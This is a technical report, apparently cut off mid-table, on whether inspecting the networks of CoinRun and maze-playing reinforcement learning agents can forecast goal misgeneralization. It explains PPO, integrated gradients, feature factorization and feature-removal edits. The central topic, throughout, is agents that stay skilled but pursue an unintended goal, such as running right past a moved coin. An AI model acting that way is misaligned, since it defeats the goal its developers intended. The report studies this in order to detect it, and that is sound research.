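# Can looking inside game-playing agents predict when they will pursue the wrong goal? The CoinRun and maze studies

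## The two games, the agents and what counts as a prediction

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its training rewarded. The best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that brought more of it. The agents discussed here run on neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that turn what the agent sees into what it does. Two agents have become the usual cases for studying whether examining the network can show what an agent will do when circumstances change. One plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of every level, and the other steers a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese.

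Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, appeals to people partly because it might help them predict how a system will behave in new situations. A review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), describes accurate prediction in new scenarios as "difficult (arguably impossible)" without understanding the internals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) make the more modest claim that understanding a system's goals should help people predict its behavior in novel contexts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, name evaluating, predicting and controlling behavior as aims of interpretability, but leave open whether present methods can deal with the failures that behavioral tests handle badly. The two games are small enough for researchers to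 gather some evidence on the claim about prediction.

### Two games with random levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin.

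At every step the agent receives one 64×64-pixel color image centered on the character, so most of the level is out of view. Because a still image doesn't show motion, the designers painted two small squares in the upper left corner that encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

CoinRun is a procedurally generated game, in which a program builds each level at random from one of about four billion numbers called seeds. This variety is meant to prevent agents from memorizing levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, it finished over 99 percent of those and about 67 percent of levels it had never seen. With 16,000 training levels, the same type of network finished about 98 percent of both. But the unseen levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin was always at the far right. An agent can finish every level in such a test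 and still go wrong on shifted levels, which differ in some way the agent never saw in training, such as having the coin in a new place.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, made CoinRun the first of sixteen games in the Procgen Benchmark. All sixteen use the same image size and the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. The Procgen version of CoinRun is much harder than the original because it lacks the painted speed squares. The main inspection of a CoinRun agent used the original game, and the best-known test with a moved coin used the Procgen version.

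Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on blanked-out images to measure what score an agent can reach without seeing the game. In CoinRun, the blind agent averaged about 5 points out of 10, which means it reached the coin in about half the levels. A score near 5 therefore doesn't show that an agent uses anything in the image, including the coin.

The Procgen maze game is simpler. The player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right or stay still, and the maze contains one piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent sees the whole maze from above, on a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares, with padding around smaller mazes. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares, and researchers can often tell from a single turn at a junction which destination the mouse is approaching. The original game puts the cheese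 anywhere in the maze, but the agent that researchers later inspected had trained only with cheese near the top-right corner.

### From picture to action

Both agents use convolutional networks, a design for processing images. The picture enters as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a small filter, itself a grid of adjustable weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, and the network usually replaces a negative total with zero. This produces a new grid, called a channel, with high numbers wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer takes all their channels as its input. Early filters can respond only to edges and patches of color, but later ones respond to combinations of these, and one may respond to something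 the size and shape of a coin.

The network shrinks the grids along the way, so each cell covers more of the picture. The maze network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, where Mini and colleagues did most of their work, the image has become 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 numbers. These numbers, called activations, change with every picture, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Because a channel keeps the layout of the image, a person can lay it over the maze and see where its activations are highest. Researchers call a channel, or a weighted mix of channels, a feature when it responds to something a person can name. Training does not require a network to form such features, so researchers have to investigate whether a given network has any.

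The layers after the last convolutional layer compute two outputs, the policy and the value function. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and the program picks the next move at random using these probabilities. The value function is a single number that estimates the reward still to come, counting later reward slightly less. A network with both outputs is called an actor-critic network, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on both games for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and in these agents the two outputs share the same convolutional layers.

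The policy and the value function share a network, but only the policy moves the character. A channel may respond to coins because they help the value function estimate future reward, yet have little influence on where the agent goes. Finding a coin detector inside the network is therefore not enough to show that the agent seeks coins.

### How PPO adjusts the network

The agents in both games learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In the standard settings for the harder Procgen levels, 256 copies of the game run in parallel for 256 steps each, producing a batch of 65,536 steps. The algorithm goes over this batch three times, adjusting the agent's weights, then discards it and plays again. Training stops at 200 million steps, after about 3,000 rounds.

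PPO adjusts the weights according to which actions turned out better than expected. For each step, it adds the reward to 0.999 times the value estimate for the next picture (the factor discounts the future), then subtracts the value estimate for the current one. If the estimate is 8 before a jump and 9 after it, and the agent has not yet reached the coin, the jump scores 0.999 × 9 − 8, or about +0.99. PPO combines such scores over the following steps to estimate the action's advantage, A. An action can therefore score well long before the agent reaches the coin, but its score depends on which pictures the value function has learned to assign high values.

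PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, within limits. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.30, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.36. This keeps one lucky batch from overturning the policy. The full objective also penalizes errors in the value function and includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, so that the agent goes on exploring.

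The designer's intention appears nowhere in this procedure. PPO receives pictures, actions and rewards, and it reinforces whatever computation produced the rewarded actions.

### Skill without the intended goal

Coin and Right are two hypothetical agents. Coin heads for the coin whenever one is in view and otherwise runs right in search of it. Right runs right until a wall stops it, regardless of where the coin is. Both jump pits and dodge saws equally well. On a training level sixty squares long, with a pit at square 20, a saw at square 41 and the coin against the end wall, both agents clear the pit and the saw, touch the coin and collect a reward of 10. Because their rewards are the same, PPO has no signal with which to correct Right. Another hundred thousand training levels would not provide one, because the generator always puts the coin against the end wall.

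If the coin is placed on a ledge at square 30, the agent Coin climbs up and takes it. The agent Right still jumps and dodges as well as before, but it runs past underneath the coin and ends up against the wall with no reward.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization roughly as a failure in which an agent trained on one reward scores badly in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path in the new environment is under two mixtures, one of agents that each seek some reward and the other of arbitrary rules for turning observations into actions. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable on average under the mixture of reward-seekers.

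They tried this test on simulated paths in a small grid world. It clearly classified a policy as a reward-seeker when the policy walked reliably to the goal's former location, but not when the policy had memorized one route and moved at random if it started elsewhere. The second policy shows a loss of skill, which is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal. The calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so in CoinRun and the mazes an agent is judged by its observed behavior.

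In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent still be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. In their example, an agent has learned to visit colored spheres in a certain order by following an expert partner. When its picture is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When its partner visits the spheres in a wrong order, it follows just as expertly and collects penalties. The extra condition matters for Right because, if its network could not pick out a coin in the middle of a level even after some tuning, Shah and colleagues would count that as a failure of capability.

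Neither definition requires the agent to contain a representation of its goal. "Goal" here describes behavior, and a researcher who searches the network for a matching part may find none. Neither definition attributes the failure to a faulty reward, either. CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, as its designers intended, but in the training levels the coin is always at the far right. Whether a network learns to pursue the coin or to head for the far right depends on the biases of its architecture and training method, and partly on chance, such as its random starting weights. Shah and colleagues concede that the concept "does not predict in advance" which goal the network will learn.

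### Explaining, editing and forecasting

Coin and Right behave alike on every training level, but their networks must differ somewhere, since they will behave differently once the coin moves. This is the reason to look inside the networks, though some findings can be much more useful than others.

Suppose Coin falls into a pit. A researcher replays the episode and finds that a channel that usually responds to the edges of pits did not activate, because a crate overlapped the edge. This may be the correct explanation for the fall. But the researcher knew the outcome before looking, and the network has tens of thousands of activations for every picture, which makes it easy to find a plausible explanation.

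A stricter test is to set that channel to zero throughout and write down beforehand that falls will become more common but deaths by saw will not. This statement could prove false, so it tests the researcher's account of the channel. But it concerns a network that the researcher has altered, usually on levels of the familiar kind. The same edit might work equally well on Right, so success would confirm how the agent avoids pits but would not show where it is going.

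A forecast from internals is a claim about how the unaltered agent will behave on shifted levels, derived from the network before anyone runs the agent on them. "This agent will run past a coin in the middle of a level" would qualify if the evidence for it came from the network. Someone who has only heard that the coin was always at the far right can guess that trouble is possible, but that guess doesn't draw on the network and applies equally to Coin and Right. Extrapolating from behavior doesn't count either. A researcher who watches an agent on fifty shifted levels may predict the next fifty quite well, but that is behavioral testing (running the agent on chosen levels and recording what it does) with some statistics added.

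This report judges the CoinRun and maze findings by whether anyone forecast an agent's behavior from its internals, or could have done so from what the inspection found. That standard may seem harsh for such young methods. It is strict because anyone who thinks of moving the coin in games like these can move it and watch what the agent does, so only a forecast from internals fully counts as anticipation. Explanations and successful edits are evidence about how a network works, and they may make such a forecast possible.

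## How features were found in the CoinRun agent

The most detailed inspection of a CoinRun agent was published in 2020. The researchers trained the agent themselves, then worked out which objects in the picture it recognizes and how each one raises or lowers its estimate of success. Their main tool was attribution, a calculation that divides a network's output among its internal activations. To make the result readable, they also grouped the activations into a few features and showed what each one responds to.

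### A network built to be readable

The agent learned to play the original CoinRun game with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as many as in the standard runs on the harder Procgen levels. It has no memory and picks each action from a single image, where the painted squares are its only information about speed. The researchers left out memory so that they could explain each decision by showing just one image.

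The researchers started from an existing design called IMPALA and used five convolutional layers instead of 12. The first layer, labeled 1a, has 16 channels and filters 7 pixels square. The other four (2a, 2b, 3a and 4a) have 32 channels each and filters 5 cells square. After every layer except 2a, a pooling step merges each two-by-two block of cells into one, which halves the width and height of the grid. Two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units follow, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A final layer outputs the value estimate and nine scores, which the program turns into probabilities for the nine actions.

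The researchers also removed IMPALA's shortcuts, which carry information past some of the layers, so that everything the agent uses has to pass through each layer in turn. But the number of layers seemed to matter most. In the deeper design, the channels that respond to objects were spread over several layers and mixed with channels that were harder to interpret. In the five-layer network, they were mostly in the third layer, 2b. The smaller network needed larger batches of experience to play as well as the original, but the changes had few other drawbacks. They make this agent easier to inspect than one trained purely for performance, whose developers would have no reason to make them.

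### Dividing up the value estimate

Because the coin is the only reward, the value function in effect estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for time. Let V(x) be this estimate for an image x. Any layer divides the network into a part A, which computes that layer's activations from the image, and a part F, which computes the estimate from those activations, so V(x) = F(A(x)). Attribution aims to determine how much each activation in A(x) contributed to the estimate.

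An obvious approach is to multiply each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the estimate would change if that activation rose slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used this approximation on a network that classifies photographs, and the CoinRun researchers took much of their method from it. But a gradient gives the slope at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to x, even though the output is entirely due to x.

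Their solution, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The CoinRun researchers applied it to a hidden layer and took as their baseline the point where every activation is zero:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ∇F lists the gradient for each activation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow in proportion from zero to their actual values. The result is one number for each channel at each position, and these numbers add up to exactly V(x) − F(0).

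Suppose a layer had only two activations, c for a coin and s for a buzzsaw, and the rest of the network computed

F(c, s) = 0.5 + 0.2c − 0.1cs.

In this made-up network, a saw lowers the estimate only if there is also a coin. For an image with c = 2 and s = 1, the estimate is 0.7. The baseline F(0, 0) is 0.5, which leaves 0.2 to divide between the two activations.

The gradient for c is 0.2 − 0.1s, and the gradient for s is −0.1c. Multiplying activations by gradients at the final point gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the coin and 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 for the saw. These sum to zero, although the estimate is above its baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the final point, c = 2α and s = α. The coin's gradient is 0.2 − 0.1α, which averages 0.15, and the saw's is −0.2α, which averages −0.1. Integrated gradients therefore give 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 for the coin and 1 × (−0.10) = −0.10 for the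 saw, which add up to 0.20, the estimate's increase over its baseline.

In practice, the researchers approximated the integral using ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. In the example, this would give 0.29 and −0.11, which total 0.18, so the sum is only roughly right.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the whole output. With every activation set to zero, as in the CoinRun baseline, the agent's estimate was instead about the same size as its average estimate. The attributions therefore describe how an estimate differs from a fairly ordinary one. The CoinRun researchers call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news" about reaching the coin.

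The total is fixed, but the split depends on the path. If the coin's activation in the example rose to 2 before the saw's activation began to rise, the coin would get 0.40 and the saw −0.20. In the opposite order, they would get 0.20 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with identical roles and values. But they admit that preferring it to a rival method, which averages over many paths, is "somewhat subjective". For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, whereas the averaging method splits it evenly. Olah and colleagues suggest that attribution may be a flawed idea, because an output can result from interactions that no division of credit among the parts captures. In their experience, the problem seemed minor for high-level features near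 a network's output. When objects interact, as a saw and a coin behind it might, an attribution is best read as one reasonable convention for dividing the credit.

### From thousands of numbers to four features

Layer 2b has 32 channels, each with a number for every position in a grid about half as wide and half as high as the image. That makes tens of thousands of attributions per image, far too many to examine. To reduce them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries.

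In the large table, each row stands for one position in one image and each column for a channel. For example, two features can reproduce the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first feature is the mix (2, 1, 0), present in the amounts 2, 1 and 0, and the second is (0, 0, 1), present in the amounts 0, 0 and 3. Real tables cannot be reproduced exactly like this, so the algorithm looks for the closest fit with a chosen number of features. Because no values are negative, features cannot cancel one another. Olah and colleagues found that this restriction gives a less compact description but seems to produce groups that are more independent and easier to interpret.

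The earlier work computed new groups for each photograph. The CoinRun researchers instead sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play and factorized them together, so each feature kept the same definition throughout an episode. They first did this with the activations, which are never negative. Of the 16 features they display, the first four respond to short left-facing walls, the speed squares or the left edge of the screen, long left-facing walls, and the left ends of platforms. Features for coins and buzzsaws come later, among those for steps and the edges of boxes.

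Next the researchers factorized the attributions. Since attributions can be negative, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of the table. The row (0.30, −0.10) from the earlier example becomes (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.10). The columns stay the same, so a saw channel counts as a single feature whether it raises or lowers the estimate. With only four features allowed, the algorithm now picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a group combining enemies moving right with the agent itself.

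This list is much more useful for understanding the game. Walls and platforms are everywhere in CoinRun, so they can dominate a factorization of activations even if the value estimate hardly depends on them. An attribution, by contrast, is large only if the channel responds and its response affects the output. Each feature also consisted almost entirely of a single channel, so the factorization had in effect picked the most relevant of the 32 channels.

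The researchers chose these features by their effect on the value estimate, which is the agent's estimate of its success, although the same calculation works for any output, including the score of a particular action. They could therefore have missed a channel that affected the agent's steering but not its value estimate.

The researchers gave each feature a color and overlaid its attributions on the game image, with positive and negative ones in separate panels. The attributions were surprisingly concentrated. In one image, ten position-channel combinations accounted for more than 80 percent of the total, ignoring signs. The full interface blurs these points slightly so that stronger attributions appear as larger patches. Viewers can step through an episode to see what raised or lowered the estimate at each moment.

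### Showing what a feature responds to

Researchers have to find out what a channel responds to before calling it a coin detector. For image classifiers, they often start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the channel's activation. The resulting images can be vivid, and Olah and colleagues could distinguish several channels for floppy dog ears, which seem to differ in how far the ears droop.

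With the CoinRun agent, the same procedure gave comparable pictures only for the first layer. For later layers, it produced featureless clouds of color. The researchers tried to improve these by shifting the image at random between adjustments, which favors patterns that survive small movements, and by penalizing the extreme colors that kept filling the middle of the picture. They also targeted mixtures of channels instead of single ones, retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and added noise to its images. None of this made a noticeable difference to the quality.

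They suggest that CoinRun requires little visual skill. The game contains few drawings, so a channel can detect a coin from a few pixels in a certain arrangement. This works on game images, but many meaningless images contain similar arrangements, and a search that starts from noise will find those first. This is a plausible guess. Randomizing the artwork did not solve the problem, which suggests that a lack of visual variety is not the only cause.

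Researchers had already had similar trouble with agents for Atari games, the older standard test in reinforcement learning. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues got an optimized image for one agent that seems to show a submarine and the seabed, but nothing readable for the outputs of another agent that plays the same game. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal got images far from any valid game screen, even with all the usual remedies. They therefore trained a second network to generate plausible screens and searched those for ones that pushed the agent's outputs to an extreme.

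One result of that search is relevant to prediction. In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues looked for screens on which the agent valued a given action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of these screens showed an almost empty oxygen meter. They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing, and when they then watched it play, it died most often from suffocation. This is close to predicting behavior from the agent's internals, but it concerned the ordinary game, and the method relied on the agent's outputs and did not identify any feature inside the network. The researchers also concede that someone could have found the flaw by reviewing recorded play.

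The CoinRun researchers turned to real observations. From the few thousand images sampled from play, they cut out the patches around the places where a feature was most active. If the patches consistently showed a coin, they labeled the feature "coin". Such and colleagues had used the same technique on a Seaquest agent, after videos of the network's activity led them to suspect that one unit detected submarines. The patches that activated the unit most contained submarines. In the CoinRun work, feature visualization therefore mostly means a collection of these patches, also known as dataset examples, which the researchers labeled by hand.

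Patches can mislead because the character and the speed squares always appear in the same places in the image, so one channel can respond to different things at different positions. To check for this, the researchers displayed the observation that activated the feature most strongly at each position. The coin feature also responds strongly in the top left corner when the horizontal speed square is white, meaning the agent is running right at full speed. The name "coin" is therefore incomplete, because the channel also carries information about rightward motion.

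The left half of the same display is mostly blank because the agent never saw a coin there during training. This weakness of dataset examples is especially serious for studying goal misgeneralization. The examples come from familiar levels, where a coin always has the same surroundings, so they cannot show how the channel would respond to a coin somewhere else. They also do not separate what activates a channel from what tends to appear beside it. Optimized images would in principle have avoided both problems, but they did not work.

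### What stayed unreadable

The researchers found features outside layer 2b much harder to interpret. The earlier layers seem to consist mostly of memorized color combinations for picking out the game's drawings, while the later ones seem to mix combinations of objects in ways the researchers could not disentangle. They suspected that this difficulty was connected to the random level generator, which varies little besides the arrangement of objects. Agents trained on few levels did have far fewer readable features.

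Information passes through the layers in order, so the network must use the positions of coins and saws to decide when to jump somewhere after layer 2b. Researchers could interpret only how the network perceives objects, and much of what would distinguish the hypothetical agents Coin and Right could lie in the later layers, which nobody could interpret.

Attribution sometimes behaved oddly. Some channels had the opposite sign from what one would expect, perhaps because attribution can be divided arbitrarily between features that usually occur together, such as coins and walls. Unusual images caused more trouble. When the network once mistook something harmless for a buzzsaw, most features showed large positive and negative attributions at once. A large part of the total also fell outside the chosen features, and the interface could only display it as a remainder. The researchers had no firm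 explanation, but they pointed out that the factorization gives every image equal weight, so rare images barely influence which features it finds. This is a problem for using the features on shifted levels, which are unusual by design.

### How far attribution can be trusted

Most research on explaining game-playing agents has used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect an output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues introduced a version that blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. One of their aims was to show whether agents make decisions for the right or wrong reasons, which is similar to asking whether a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin.

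In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 publications. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, and many people had concluded that agents learn to aim for it. When the researchers mirrored or shifted the bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In the maze game Amidar, the map strongly highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse but hardly changed the highlighting, so the map did not reveal the problem.

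A highlighted object is weak evidence of what an agent is trying to do. In CoinRun, strong positive attribution on coins would not show that the agent seeks coins. Right could produce the same attributions, since a coin means the end of the level is near. The CoinRun method does avoid one common criticism, because it attributes the estimate to object-detecting channels instead of individual pixels. The researchers also tested some of their features by editing the network's weights, while most of the claims in that survey had less support.

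Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether saliency maps reflect the network at all. They replaced the output layer's weights with random ones, which should change any faithful map considerably. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little, apparently because the method measures effects on all actions together. Measuring only the effect on the chosen action largely fixed this. In a second test, they hid the whole image, then uncovered pixels in the order of importance given by the map and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. None of the five methods did well on every version of this test. On one version, random maps beat all five methods in two of the four games until the researchers changed the settings.

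Huber and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, so their scores do not apply directly to CoinRun, but their comparison of values and actions is more relevant. The method that best captured why an agent preferred one action was poor at capturing how highly the agent valued its situation, and the methods that did well on the situation were weaker on the action. For instance, the on-screen score appeared regularly in maps from the other methods but in none of the action-specific maps the researchers examined. The CoinRun features, which were chosen by value attribution, may likewise differ from the features that matter for movement.

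Explanations of a trained network are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) warn in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that an explanation can therefore be "plausible, confident, and wrong" without anyone noticing. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every step is known and gradients can be calculated. In Space Invaders, an ordinary gradient showed no influence of the joystick on the screen, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number that changes in jumps, and the gradient of a jump is zero almost everywhere. A modified calculation recovered the correct connection. So far, they have tested only explanations of the console, not of agents that learned to play.

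*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. The researchers added up saliency over whole objects, averaged it over many images, tracked it through training and repeated the main analyses with other saliency methods. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn the value of each action, ended up with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with PPO and a related method. Changing the color of the bricks severely reduced the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents, at times almost to zero, but had little effect on the other agents. Changing the color of the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, affected neither group.

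Here a measurement of the network agreed with behavior under a change the agents had never seen in training. Beylier and colleagues do not report recording a prediction before they recolored the bricks, so the result does not count as a forecast. It also concerns which objects an agent depends on, which is easier to establish than what the agent is pursuing.

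## What the CoinRun features explained, and the edits that tested them

The trained CoinRun agent failed about 1 level in 200. The researchers replayed a few of these failures in their interface and followed, frame by frame, how coins, enemies and buzzsaws raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. They could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three hand-picked cases and did not say how many others they had examined or how many they had failed to explain.

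### Three failed levels

In one level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent moved too far to the right. When the saw reappeared, the agent could not avoid it because the left and right buttons have less effect during a jump than on the ground.

Most of the evidence for this explanation is visible in a recording of the game, which shows the enemy covering the saw. The agent has no memory, so a saw can't influence its next action while it is covered. The interface also offers a way to check the explanation against the network. If the explanation is right, the negative attribution on the saw should disappear while the enemy covers it and return afterward.

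Another failure involved a button with two functions. In CoinRun, pressing up prepares a jump, which starts at the next action other than up. Pressing down right after up cancels the jump, but if the character is standing on a box, pressing down makes it step off. According to the researchers, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Under the game's rules, pressing down caused the step. That the agent was trying to delay a jump is an interpretation, and value attributions cannot confirm it, because they break down the agent's estimate of success and do not explain why it chose a button.

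In the remaining case, the agent jumped toward a platform but did not move far enough right to land on it. The view stays centered on the character, so the jump had moved the platform below the bottom edge of the picture. Here too, the agent could not take into account something it no longer saw.

Chance often contributed as well, because the program draws every action at random from the policy. If a potentially harmful action has a 0.1 percent probability at each step, it will occur at least once in about 18 percent of 200-step levels, though often when it does no damage. The interface lists the network's outputs and the actions drawn, so a viewer can distinguish an unlucky draw from an action the policy favored.

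Explanations from watching replays can be wrong. Saliency maps for the game Amidar gave Atrey and colleagues the impression that enemies stood out more when they were close to the player. They measured this over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away, and found practically no relationship between saliency and distance. A similar check in CoinRun would restart the level just before the jump, without the enemy, to see whether the agent clears the saw. The CoinRun researchers did not report any such test.

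The hidden saw and the missing platform are still plausible explanations, since a network without memory cannot react to what is outside the current image. But this also limits how much the inspection contributed, because anyone who knows that the agent acts on single images can predict trouble with hidden hazards and build levels to test for it. All three cases are also failures of skill on ordinary levels, so they don't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin.

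### Objects that were not there

The researchers also looked for errors that had not cost the agent a level. They searched recorded play with generalized advantage estimation, the statistic that PPO used during training to score the agent's actions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it in two steps:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

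Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The first line is PPO's score for a single step, calculated from the reward rₜ, the discount factor γ and the value estimates V for two successive pictures. The second line adds the scores of later steps, with λ controlling how quickly their weights shrink. The CoinRun researchers kept their training settings of γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so each later step counts about 0.949 times as much as the one before it. An unusually high or low total means something unexpected happened or the value estimate was wrong.

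This search found two frames in which the network had apparently detected an object that was not there. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. The researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, and concluded that the network had mistaken it for a coin. In the other, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for one step. The network seemed to have mistaken the agent's own character, gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the character accounted for most of the effect.

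The formula shows why such misread frames get extreme scores. Suppose the estimate went straight back from 85 to 94 percent after the false buzzsaw, and everything afterward went as expected. The total for the misread frame is then 0.999 × 0.94 − 0.85, or about +0.089, as if the agent had just done something remarkably good. For the frame before it, the fall in the estimate contributes −0.091, but the recovery adds 0.949 × 0.089, so the total is only about −0.006, which is almost normal.

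Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did, so a behavioral test that recorded only deaths and coins would have missed both. The researchers located the frames with a calculation on the value estimates, which are part of the network's output, so they did not need to look at the hidden layers to find the errors. They then used attribution to identify which object the network had apparently detected, and where.

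Claims that a network "mistook" one thing for another can be hard to test. Atrey and colleagues quote a published claim that an Atari agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and ask how anyone could show it to be false. The CoinRun claims are easier to test. If the network mistook the yellow-brown shape for a coin, repainting the shape should remove the jump in the estimate. The diagnosis of the false buzzsaw is less secure, because attribution gave odd results in that frame.

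The false coin was beside a wall. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every CoinRun level, so a coin detector could come to depend partly on the wall. If it did, it might respond more weakly to a coin in the open. The researchers could have tried to predict this from the agent's internals, but they did not, and a single frame would have been weak evidence.

### Editing a feature out of the weights

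The researchers considered these explanations mostly qualitative and wanted a quantitative test, so they edited the network's weights by hand to make one copy of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. If they had identified the features correctly, each copy should start to die from the hazard it could no longer detect and otherwise play as before.

Each feature is a direction v, a list of 32 numbers that gives the weight of each channel in layer 2b. From v, the researchers calculated the matrix

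P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of activations unchanged, vvᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of v, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the activations at some position by P subtracts whatever part of them lies along v and keeps the rest. Mathematicians call this an orthogonal projection.

Suppose a layer had three channels and the buzzsaw feature was v = (2, 1, 0). Then ‖v‖² = 5, and the rows of P are (0.2, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The activations (4, 2, 3) are twice the buzzsaw pattern plus 3 in the third channel. Multiplying them by P gives (0, 0, 3), which removes the buzzsaw pattern and leaves the third channel unchanged.

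The researchers built this step into the weights of the next layer, 3a. If a filter in the example had the weights (3, −1, 2), its response to (4, 2, 3) would be 12 − 2 + 6 = 16. Multiplying the weights by P turns them into (1, −2, 2), and the response falls to 4 − 4 + 6 = 6. The original filter would also give 6 for (0, 0, 3), so the new weights have the same effect as removing the buzzsaw pattern first and then applying the old weights. The change is permanent, unlike the steering vectors in the maze study, which act on activations while the agent runs.

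In the real network, the filters of layer 3a cover five by five cells and connect 32 incoming channels to 32 outgoing ones. The researchers multiplied the 32-by-32 matrix at each of the 25 positions by P. Because each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as setting the 800 weights from that channel, out of the layer's 25,600, to zero.

The edit also tests whether features chosen for their effect on the value estimate matter to the policy. Everything the policy receives from layer 2b passes through layer 3a, so the edit removes the feature from the policy's input too. If a channel mattered only to the value estimate, removing it would not make the agent run into saws.

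### What the edited agents ran into

The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object the agent hit. They also tested the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to find out how often an agent fails when it cannot see them. The percentages are shares of all levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
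| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

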